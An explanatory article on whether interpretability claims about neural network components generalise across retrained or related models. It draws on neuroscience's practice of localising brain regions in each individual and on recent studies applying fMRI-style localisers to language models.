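# Whether interpretability claims about neural networks must be verified for each model instance

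## The question, and why networks trained alike can differ inside

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers, called parameters or weights, that these calculations use. Because nobody chooses them by hand, nobody knows at the outset what any one part of the finished network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, and many of their results are claims that a particular part of a network does a particular job.

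In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a hypothetical study of Pythia-14M, a small language model with 14 million parameters from a suite that the research group EleutherAI released for study. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through six layers. Each layer has four attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers want to know which heads connect adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox" and "lazy" to "dog". They run their tests and report two "noun phrase heads", heads 1 and 2 in layer 4.

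If someone retrains Pythia-14M on the same text from a different random start, Trott sees basically no reason to expect that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 will again be the ones that link adjectives to nouns. He then asks whether some broader claim still holds. The original finding combines two claims, that the network has a part that does this job and that the part consists of those two heads. A more thorough study would also explain how the heads do it. A retrained network could have noun phrase heads in other places, or have them in the same places but compute the answer differently.

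If location claims carried over between networks, researchers could map one network carefully and use that map for its relatives; otherwise, they would have to map each new network separately. They have seldom checked whether the claims carry over. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more work on training dynamics, points out that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small (the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019), they typically do not know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether GPT-2 Small would still have it if trained from another seed.

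### What counts as one model, and how researchers map it

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of layers and heads), its initial parameters, and its dataset. The initial parameters are random numbers generated from a seed, a single number that fixes the whole random sequence. The seed often fixes the order of the training data as well. Trott's definition has no separate symbol for that order, so it has to count as part of the dataset. Models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds are called reseeded models. Most models are published without reseeded versions, since each one requires a full training run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 such runs to the Pythia suite, which now has ten seeds at each of five sizes.

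A component is any part of a network that researchers say has a function. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a group of these, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers study components through their activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a given input. The network's weights stay the same for every input.

Researchers can study activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off them, such as whether a noun is plural. A probe that scores well shows that the information is present, but does not show that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, noting that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task never required.

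Researchers interfere with a network to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove a component's activity, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, and measure what the network can no longer do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and convert this result into a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance with the ablation to performance without it. If accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers save a component's activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. If activity from "the lazy fox" makes the network treat a quick fox as a lazy one, the component carries the information about the adjective.

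A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits are at once necessary, sufficient and small, and by the survey's estimate a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A circuit is therefore an approximation even in the network where researchers found it. It also depends on the method used to find it. According to Hu and colleagues, activation patching results can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures success. Two circuits can therefore differ even when the networks do not, so anyone comparing networks has to use the same method on each.

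### Swapping two neurons

The plainest reason to distrust a component's number is algebraic, and a network with two neurons is enough to show it:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight w, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight a. The first neuron has w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 2, and the second has w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 3. For x = 2, only the first neuron is active, so f(2) = 2·2 = 4. For x = −2, only the second is active, so f(−2) = 3·2 = 6.

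Swapping the neurons gives neuron 1 the weights −1 and 3 and neuron 2 the weights 1 and 2. This only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every x. Yet ablating neuron 1 has opposite effects in the two networks. Without it, the original network outputs 0 for x = 2 and still outputs 6 for x = −2, while the swapped network still outputs 4 for x = 2 and outputs 0 for x = −2. "Neuron 1 handles positive inputs" is therefore true of the original network and false of the swapped one, although nobody could tell them apart by testing their inputs and outputs.

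The same holds for a layer of any width. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this general case as permutation symmetry. If each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of a sum. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a layer of M neurons has M! orderings, which is 24 for four neurons and more than 3.6 million for ten. In ReLU networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged, so the strength of a neuron's response is partly arbitrary.

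Ordinary training doesn't favor any particular ordering of the neurons in a layer, because their starting weights normally come from the same distribution and the training rule treats them all alike. Every ordering of the trained layer is therefore equally probable, and each neuron's index is a matter of chance.

Attention heads can also be reordered within their layer without changing the result, because they work in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows this with the corresponding formula. In a few modified architectures, a head's position does matter. Even if every retrained Pythia-14M had exactly two noun phrase heads, both in layer 4, the chance of finding them at numbers 1 and 2 again would be one in six, because the layer's four heads make six possible pairs.

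The residual stream allows even more freedom. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, it is the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so one could rotate them without changing the computation. A probe's weights refer to those axes, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on a model from one seed to work on a model from another until someone has worked out how the two sets of axes line up.

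Unlike the order of heads within a layer, the order of layers matters because they run in sequence. Layer 5 uses layer 4's output, never the reverse, so swapping them would in general change what the network computes. "Layer 4" thus has a meaning that "head 2" lacks. Even so, a given function can end up in different layers in different training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that the layer with the heads most important for resolving ambiguous words varied across seeds of Pythia-14M.

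Permutation symmetry accounts for only one way in which retrained networks might differ. If they differed only in the order of their parts, a researcher could work out the right relabelling once and then translate every location claim. But a second training run might also spread the work of two attention heads over three, or arrive at a different method altogether. The symmetry means that a component's number in the old network is no guide to the new one. Only experiments can settle whether the component has a counterpart there at all.

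### From identical copies to other families

How much one should expect to carry over depends on how two models are related, and five relations cover the cases that matter here.

An identical copy has the same trained weights, so it performs the same arithmetic on the same inputs. By Trott's definition, it hardly counts as a second instance. It needs no new mapping, because a map of the original is just as accurate for the copy.

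A descendant is a model made by training an existing model further, for example by fine-tuning a general language model to follow instructions. This training starts from the parent's finished weights, so head 2 of layer 4 in the descendant is the same head as in the parent, but the extra training may have changed what it does.

A model retrained from a new random seed has the same architecture and data as the original, but none of its neurons or heads derives from one in the original, and only the layer numbers mean the same thing in both models.

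Models of different sizes, such as Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, may share training data and a general design, but the larger one can have more layers and more heads in each layer. Even a reference to "layer 4" then has to be converted, perhaps to a fraction of total depth, before the models can be compared. Models from different families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, also differ in their training data and usually in details of their architecture.

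### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) offers a more hopeful conjecture, called universality, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the third of the paper's three claims about neural networks, all of which it presents as speculative. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. Permutation symmetry is no objection to universality, because the hypothesis is about which kinds of features and circuits training produces and makes no prediction about their index numbers.

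Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. In four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), they found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They also saw a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They considered correlated activity too weak a standard, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features. For better evidence, they said, researchers would have to characterise a feature properly, show that it forms in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each.

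They also explained how universality would affect research. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. It could also be partly true, so that some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh for each model. In their view, circuits research would continue even if universality were mostly false, just as anatomy would continue if every species had an unrelated body plan, but few people would then study any animals besides humans and a couple of domestic ones.

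Six years on, the in-between world looks the most likely. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also converge. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. Support for the strong form comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Hu and colleagues similarly read the literature on circuits as showing that the algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model scale, even when the components that carry it out change.

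### Describing one network or finding general laws

Whether this is a problem depends on what a researcher wants to know. Trott borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws and treats the individuals it examines as a sample from a population. "Heads 1 and 2 of layer 4" can be a complete answer for a researcher with an idiographic goal, but for one with a nomothetic goal it is a single data point, and it is not obvious what population it comes from. Nobody has assembled a representative sample of language models, and the available ones exist because a company or laboratory had some use for them.

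Trott thinks interpretability mostly aims to be nomothetic, that is, to find general laws, and he cites the hope for universal circuits as evidence. He considers the objection that automated tools may soon map any new model quickly, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that a theory of what makes two models alike would still be valuable as a mark of scientific progress and as a vocabulary for describing the maps. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't answer the practical half of the objection. Someone who has to vouch for one deployed model has an idiographic question, about that model alone, and a quick and reliable map of it would answer that question.

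### Five ways in which a claim may carry over

A head's index cannot carry over from one model to another, so Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" that could. He takes the idea from neuroscientists, who also have to match parts across individuals that are never identical. The example claims below apply his axes to the invented noun phrase heads.

| Axis | What corresponds | Example claim |
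|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every seed of Pythia-14M has heads whose ablation breaks the tie between adjective and noun. |
| Developmental | When it emerges in training | The heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens in every seed. |
| Positional | Where it sits, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth | The heads sit about halfway through the layers, in small models and large ones. |
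| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads always come one layer after heads that attend to the preceding token. |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights always occupy the same region of weight space. |

Trott thinks that probably only the functional axis is strictly necessary. Two circuits that do different things are not the same circuit, however similar their position or timing. Circuits that do the same thing may still differ on every other axis, as different organisms reach the same end by different means. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence and detail. His best example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came next, so after "A B C A B" it favours C. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar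 relative depths, and always work with an earlier head that attends to the preceding token. This evidence covers four of the five axes, and Trott knows of no study of the fifth. In his own experiment on heads that attend to the preceding token, the timing of their emergence was much more consistent across seeds than their location.

On the functional axis, Trott's example of a match is two circuits that change behaviour in similar ways when each is knocked out. But as Hu and colleagues point out, the same effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what a component does. Matching ablation results in two models are therefore good evidence that both have a component that does the job, but much weaker evidence that both do it by the same method.

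### Counting what two maps share

Jaccard overlap is a common measure of agreement between two maps. It is the number of items in both maps divided by the number in at least one, and it runs from 0 for maps with nothing in common to 1 for identical maps. If one map lists heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, and another lists head 2 of layer 4 and head 3 of layer 3, they share one head out of three, so the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33.

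Whether 0.33 is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two random pairs from all 24 heads of Pythia-14M have an average overlap of about 0.06. If both pairs are drawn from the same four-head layer, the average is about 0.39, so a score of 0.33 is no higher than chance.

The overlap of head numbers is a sensible way to compare a model with its descendant, because the numbers refer to the same heads. It can mislead badly when the models were trained from different seeds, since two networks that are identical except for how their heads are numbered could easily score zero. Researchers then have to match components first, by what they respond to or what they do, or else compare items whose names mean the same thing across seeds, such as layers.

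## Mapping brain regions in each person separately

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they try to find which part of the human brain does a particular job, and they have worked on it for much longer. Their main tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner measures these changes in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each two to four millimetres across and containing a great many neurons. To generalise across people, a researcher has to decide which voxels in one brain correspond to which in another.

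Researchers have usually compared brains using a common coordinate system. Software stretches each brain scan to fit a template and gives every voxel three coordinates, and the researchers average all their volunteers' activity at each point. These coordinates are more informative than an attention head's number because human brains share an anatomical plan. According to *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, the regions that respond selectively to faces, places, speech or language are in roughly the same place in virtually every neurotypical participant, but their exact locations vary considerably. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) point out in *Divide and conquer* that even primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has different coordinates in different people, although it follows the same fold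 of the brain in everybody.

Averaging misaligned brains can blend two regions into one. Suppose one strip of cortex responds to sentences, the strip beside it responds to any difficult task, and the border between them shifts by a centimetre from person to person. At a coordinate near the border, half the volunteers have tissue that responds to sentences and half have tissue that responds to difficult tasks. The average shows a modest response to both, so the researcher concludes that this spot does both jobs, although in each volunteer it does only one. Averaging can also hide a region when people's regions overlap too little for any one coordinate to reach significance. EvLab's *FAQ*, from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, gives the example of the fusiform face area, which often fails to show up in group analyses although every individual has it.

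By 2010, findings about language in the brain seemed to conflict. Imaging studies had attributed grammar, word meaning and speech sounds to parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Other studies had found that many of the brain's language regions were also active during music, arithmetic and working memory tasks. Yet decades of research on patients with brain damage had found highly selective losses of language. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, suspected that averaging across people was partly responsible and tried a method that vision researchers already used.

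### Faces against objects

The fusiform face area is a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Researchers find it with a localiser, a short test that contrasts two sets of stimuli. A volunteer in the scanner views blocks of faces and blocks of objects, and the researcher defines that person's face area as the voxels around the fusiform gyrus that respond reliably more to faces. In separate scans for the main experiment, the researcher might show upside-down faces and measure the average response in those voxels. The next volunteer takes the same localiser and almost certainly ends up with a different set of voxels.

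Choosing voxels with one scan and measuring their responses with another guards against mistaking noise for an effect. Suppose a patch of 1,000 voxels responds identically to faces and objects, so any measured difference is noise. The 100 voxels with the largest differences will still average about 1.75 standard deviations above zero, because the researcher picked the largest. In a second scan the noise is different, and the same 100 voxels average about zero. Saxe and colleagues use the term "voxel-sniffing" for searching for the voxel that best shows an effect and then presenting its response as evidence for that effect.

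They also report a comparison in which researchers defined the face area either from each person's own data or from the group's, then measured its responses on fresh data. The group version responded less to faces and tended to respond more to everything else. Its outline included neighbouring tissue in some people and missed part of the face area in others, which made the area look less specialised than it is.

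### Sentences against non-words

Language is harder to map because the activity spreads over much of the left hemisphere and has no obvious borders. Fedorenko and colleagues had people read sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", and strings of pronounceable non-words, such as "boker desh he the driles". People can sound out both, but only the sentences have words whose meanings combine, so voxels that respond more to the sentences are probably involved in word meaning or sentence structure. The test takes 15 to 20 minutes, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

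Twelve people read sentences and non-words without doing any other task. Sentences are more interesting than non-words, so the difference in brain activity could have reflected alertness alone. The researchers therefore gave thirteen other people a memory task, in which they had to say whether a given word or non-word had just appeared. Non-words are harder to remember, so any extra effort would now increase activity for the non-words instead. The activity looked much the same in both groups.

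All 25 people showed activity in the left temporal and frontal lobes, but the regions identified by a standard group analysis contained only 34.8% of the individuals' active voxels. The researchers then devised a method they called group-constrained subject-specific, which uses the group only to decide where to look.

They overlaid the 25 individual maps and counted, at each voxel, how many people showed a significant preference for sentences. The highest count was 18. An algorithm then divided this overlap map into 180 parcels by growing each one outwards from a local peak. Most parcels contained active voxels from only one or a few people, so the researchers kept the 16 in which at least 20 of the 25 people had an active voxel. Within each parcel, they defined each person's region as that person's active voxels. The parcel served only as a search area and could be much larger than the region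 itself. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, it was more than six times as large as the average person's region.

Later studies changed the last step. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, measured each person's response in the 10% of voxels in a parcel that responded most strongly to language relative to the control condition. This gives everyone a region of the same size, however strong their signal. But it also finds a "region" in people whose data in that parcel are only noise. Researchers can detect this mistake with held-out data. Lipkin and colleagues chose the voxels using all runs but one, measured the response in the remaining run, repeated this for every run and averaged the results.

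Fedorenko and colleagues put their 16 regions through similar checks. Each region had to prefer sentences in held-out data, in twelve new people, and when those people listened instead of reading. It also had to respond more to sentences than to a blank fixation period. Ten regions passed every check. The researchers kept three more that narrowly failed one check and dropped the other three. In all 13 remaining regions, the preference for sentences was stronger when the region was defined in each person separately than when it was defined from the group.

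In the same data, the fine pattern of activity within regions differed considerably between people. Within each of the 13 parcels, the researchers correlated the voxel-by-voxel preference for sentences in odd-numbered runs with that in even-numbered runs. The average correlation was 0.52 when both sets of runs came from the same person and 0.10 when they came from different people. Almost everyone showed the preference for sentences, but knowing which voxels showed it in one person helped very little in predicting which would show it in another. The 16 original parcels also captured only half of the average person's active voxels, so the common set of regions leaves out much that is particular to each brain.

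A localiser takes up scanning time that researchers could spend on the main experiment. Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012), in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, compared analyses with and without individual localisers, keeping the total amount of data the same. The analyses with individual localisers still usually did better, both at detecting real responses and at distinguishing neighbouring regions that do different things.

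### An atlas of 806 people

Lipkin and colleagues gathered language localiser scans from 806 adults. In each person, they marked the 10% of voxels whose response to language most exceeded their response to the control condition, selecting from the whole brain rather than within parcels. They then calculated the percentage of people in whom each coordinate was marked. If the marked voxels had fallen at random, that percentage would have been about 10% at every coordinate.

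The highest share for any voxel was 82% in the left hemisphere and 64% in the right. When the researchers aligned the brains by the surface of the cortex instead of by volume, these maxima rose to 90% and 80%. Coordinates are therefore useful, but even the best one in the standard version of the atlas falls outside the language network in nearly one person in five.

The true shares are probably a little lower. The team left out sessions in which a person's odd and even runs disagreed outright, and when someone had several sessions, it used the most consistent one. Marking ten per cent of each person's brain also includes voxels with only a weak preference for language. A stricter cut could only lower the shares, because it would mark a subset of the same voxels in each person.

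Lipkin and colleagues recommend running a localiser whenever possible, and they built the atlas for cases where nobody can run one, such as reinterpreting old studies that reported only coordinates. Group regions drawn from the atlas still underestimate the response to language compared with regions found in each person.

### The dispute of 2006

Localisers had become standard in much of vision research when Karl Friston and colleagues criticised them in *A critique of functional localisers* (2006). In their reply defending localisers, Saxe and colleagues compared a functional region to the Gulf Stream, which can leave the American coast a hundred kilometres further north or south at different times. Oceanographers locate the current before taking their measurements, and on this view neuroscientists should do the same with functional regions.

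Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that nobody disputed that the position of a function may differ between people. They said researchers could deal with this by analysing each person's brain voxel by voxel, without averaging across people. They objected to running the localiser as a separate session and then reducing a whole region to its average. They wanted the localising contrast built into the main experiment. For example, a study of upside-down faces would show both faces and objects upright and upside down, use the stronger response to faces than to objects to select voxels, and test the effect of turning the pictures over at each of those voxels.

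Part of the dispute was statistical. Saxe and colleagues claimed that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels massively increases statistical power. With a simple correction for multiple tests, a researcher who examines 50,000 voxels needs a p-value below 0.000001 at any one of them, while one who examines ten regions needs a p-value below only 0.005. Friston and Henson called the claim "nonsense" because the gain comes from searching a smaller volume, and a whole-brain analysis can restrict its search to the same volume. They were right about the source of the gain, but researchers still have to find that volume in each brain, and a localiser is a good way to do so.

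A stronger objection to localisers is that a region's average response represents its voxels accurately only if they all respond alike. Using a separate localiser also assumes that a preference for faces stays the same whatever task the person is doing. Saxe and colleagues answered that a researcher can use a region as a landmark without assuming it is a single unit. Researchers have also used localisers to show that some regions are not specialised at all, including frontal and parietal areas that respond during a wide range of tasks.

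One of Friston and Henson's objections was that a localiser can hide differences between people. If some people process faces in one place and others in another, a researcher who labels both places "the face area" will never notice the difference. The same can happen when researchers match the components of neural networks by function alone. Parcels are a partial safeguard, because they stop researchers from counting a region that turns up far from its usual place. With parcels alone, though, researchers cannot tell a person who lacks the region from one who has it elsewhere, so Fedorenko and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole brain.

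Friston and Henson suspected that localisers would disappear, but by 2022 Lipkin and colleagues described a move away from group averages and towards analysing individuals. They come from the laboratory behind the language localiser and are hardly neutral, but the method is clearly still in use. The disagreement has also narrowed. Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko extended individual localisation to voxel-by-voxel analysis of the whole brain, and showed how to apply it to existing data with several runs per person, even without a separate localiser.

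### Scanning one person twice

All of this assumes that a localiser finds roughly the same voxels each time. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, thought that researchers had paid too little attention to this assumption. They scanned 45 people twice in one session with two localisers. One contrasted written words with a blank fixation period, to find a reading area. The other contrasted pictures of objects with scrambled versions of them, to find an area for recognising objects.

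Between the two scans, the voxel with the strongest response moved by 7.4 mm on average for words and 8.3 mm for objects. For each localiser, twelve people had peaks more than 12 mm apart. The researchers then measured how far the two sets of active voxels agreed, using the ratio

R = 2 × (voxels active in both scans) / (voxels active in scan 1 + voxels active in scan 2)

This ratio, the Dice coefficient, runs from 0 to 1 like the Jaccard overlap but is higher for partial agreement, so a Dice score of R corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of R/(2 − R). With the most lenient threshold for calling a voxel active, R was 0.64 for words and 0.60 for objects. With the strictest threshold, R averaged about 0.21, or 0.12 on the Jaccard scale, and the researchers could not find an object area in 18 of the 45 people.

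Some of the apparent variation between people must be measurement noise. A person's peak for objects lay on average 9 mm from the group's peak, hardly further than it moved between two scans of the same person. But noise can't explain all of the variation. For words, the distance to the group's peak was 15 mm, about twice the shift between scans. In the language study by Fedorenko and colleagues, noise affected comparisons within a person as much as those between people, yet the correlation was five times higher within a person.

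Part of the poor agreement also comes from using a fixed threshold. If 100 voxels pass it in one scan and only 20 in the other, R cannot exceed 2 × 20/120, or 0.33, even when all 20 are among the 100. Taking the top 10% of voxels in each scan avoids this, because both sets are then the same size. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) used that rule in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, when they tested a faster version of the language localiser on 24 people. The faster version shows each word for 200 milliseconds instead of 450, which cuts a run from about six minutes to three and a half.

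The Dice score was 0.75 between two runs of the standard version, 0.72 between two runs of the fast version, and 0.69 between a standard run and a fast run. Picking 10% of the voxels at random would give an expected score of 0.10. The fast version also produced a larger difference between sentences and non-words. The Dice scores are much higher than those of Duncan and colleagues, but we can't attribute all of the difference to the top-10% rule, because the scanner, the task and the brain regions also differed.

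Most of these comparisons come from a single visit to the scanner. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) scanned 24 volunteers on two different days, using a German version of the language task intended for planning brain surgery. They concluded that defining regions in each person makes the results more reliable.

A network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same input, so interpretability researchers don't have to deal with scanner noise. But a different set of test sentences can still produce a different map of the same network. To judge whether a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 between two networks is a sign that they differ, researchers need to know the overlap between two maps of one network made with different test sentences.

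### Aligning brains by their responses

A localiser matches regions between people, but not the individual voxels within those regions. The voxels in one person's face area may have no counterparts in another's. In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2011), James Haxby and colleagues avoided this problem with a method they called hyperalignment, which ignores anatomy within the area and matches brains by what they respond to.

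An example with two voxels per person illustrates the principle. In Anna's brain, a face produces the response (1, 0) and a house produces (0, 1). In Ben's, a face produces (0, 1) and a house produces (1, 0). A classifier trained on Anna's responses learns that high activity in the first voxel means a face, so it misclassifies all of Ben's. Swapping Ben's two axes makes every classification correct, because his brain makes the same distinction as Anna's with the voxels reversed.

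Real areas have hundreds of voxels, and the match is rarely a simple swap. Haxby and colleagues had their volunteers watch a feature film, so that everyone saw the same thing at the same moment. Each person's data then form a table X with a row for every moment of the film and a column for every voxel. For two people, A and B, hyperalignment looks for the rotation R (reflections are allowed) that brings the rows as close together as possible:

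minimise ‖X_A − X_B·R‖²

Repeating this across the group gives a common space, which the researchers could reduce to 35 dimensions. They tested it by training a classifier on some people's responses and using it to identify what another person was looking at. The classifier did far better than when brains were aligned by anatomy, and about as well as one trained on that person's own data. The tests included pictures from separate experiments as well as the film, so the alignment captured something more general than reactions to one plot.

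A probe trained on one network's residual stream needs the same kind of alignment before it can work on another's. Hyperalignment shows that, at least for visual areas of the brain, such an alignment can preserve fine detail. Researchers still have to measure each new brain, because the rotation has to come from that person's own responses to the film. Since the rotation can mix all the voxels in an area, a good match doesn't show where in the area any particular response is located.

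### One rhythm from many circuits

Two people can share a brain region and its pattern of responses but differ in how their neurons produce that pattern. fMRI is too coarse to show whether they do, but Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied the question in a much smaller system in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). Their subject was the pyloric network, a handful of neurons that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists can recognise the same types of neuron in every animal, so matching components between animals is relatively easy.

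Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell computer model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and electrical properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. Unlike the equivalent networks made by reordering or rescaling a ReLU network's neurons, these circuits follow no simple rule, and the researchers found them by brute-force search.

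The study was a simulation, so it shows how real animals could differ but doesn't measure how much they do. Still, it suggests that researchers can't assume a given synapse matters equally in two circuits just because both have the same cells firing in the same order.

### Scanning a new person

Before scanning a new adult, neuroscientists know that the person almost certainly has language regions, and they can use the parcels to find roughly where these are in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They can also expect the regions to respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words, whether read or heard. In the study by Tuckute and colleagues, the regions showed no response above baseline during a demanding spatial memory task. Researchers learned all this by mapping hundreds of people individually and checking the results on new people, rather than by studying one brain closely.

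Researchers find the voxels themselves again in each new person, which now takes a few minutes. When no scan is possible, the atlas gives the probability that a given coordinate belongs to the language network, but Lipkin and colleagues warn against basing clinical decisions on that probability alone.

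## Brain-style localisers applied to language models

The language localiser needs only two lists of stimuli and a record of the responses, so researchers can run it on a language model much as they run it on a person. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran it on 18 models from families that include GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used the neuroscientists' stimuli, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and treated each unit of a model like a voxel.

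### From voxels to units

A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream, read at the end of a layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, so it has 131,072 units. The researchers gave the model one item at a time and recorded every unit's activation at the last token. They cut every item off at 12 tokens because language models split unfamiliar strings into many short tokens, which would have made the non-word items longer than the sentences.

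Each unit then has 240 readings for sentences and 240 for non-words. The researchers ranked the units with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

Here m is the average size of the unit's activation for sentences (S) or non-words (N), and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 for sentences and 1.0 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Its t-value is 0.2/0.046, or about 4.4. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 2, the t-value would be 1.1. The researchers call the 1% of units with the highest t-values (1,310 units in Llama-3-8B) the model's language network.

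This procedure returns a network from any model, just as the top-10% rule does in brain studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore ablated the selected units in ten of the models and compared the damage with the effect of ablating the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. They repeated the random draw three times for each model.

Before any ablation, all of the models the researchers show complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but after losing its language units it mostly repeated the word "fool". The researchers also measured accuracy on three collections of tests covering grammar and language understanding. Ablating 0.125% of units, which would be 164 units in Llama-3-8B, lowered accuracy with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. Cohen's d is the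 difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 counts as large. Models got much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, but their scores fell much less on some tests of inference, which may depend on other units.

On fresh stimuli, the strength of the language units' responses followed roughly the same order as in the brain's language regions. The units responded most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They also responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code. Random units had a different response profile. The results were weaker when the researchers used the units to predict activity in people's language regions. The language units predicted it better than random units when the researchers used very few of them, but at 1% of the model they had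 no reliable advantage in either brain dataset.

People with damage confined to their language regions can often still calculate and reason, but this finding did not carry over to language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives every task as text, so a model that can no longer process text fails at everything. Their ablations are good evidence that the selected units matter for language, but they don't show that these units matter only for language.

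### Reasoning and other minds

Neuroscientists have localisers for other abilities too, and AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two of them on ten models tuned to follow instructions. One is for the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more strongly to harder tasks, and it compares hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. The other is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, and it compares ten stories about a person's mistaken belief with ten about an outdated photograph or document.

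If a model has units for demanding tasks, ablating them should hurt performance more on harder mathematics problems. The researchers saw this clearly in only three of the ten models. In four models, ablating the theory-of-mind units did more harm than ablating random units. Phi-3.5-mini showed the mathematics effect but not the theory-of-mind effect. Either the models differ in whether they keep these abilities in a small set of units, or the localisers are bad at finding the units.

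Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found reasons to doubt the localisers. The team included two researchers from the earlier study. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model they set 1% of the units to zero, choosing either the most active units according to the localiser, the least active ones, or a random selection, which they drew 15 times.

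Ablating the least active units is a stricter control than ablating random ones. Random ablation shows how much harm comes from losing any 1% of the model. If the localiser ranks units by their importance to the task, ablating the least active ones should do no more harm than random ablation. But across the six benchmarks, ablating the most active units did not do significantly more harm than ablating the controls. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating either the most active or the random ones. Ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser also lowered performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

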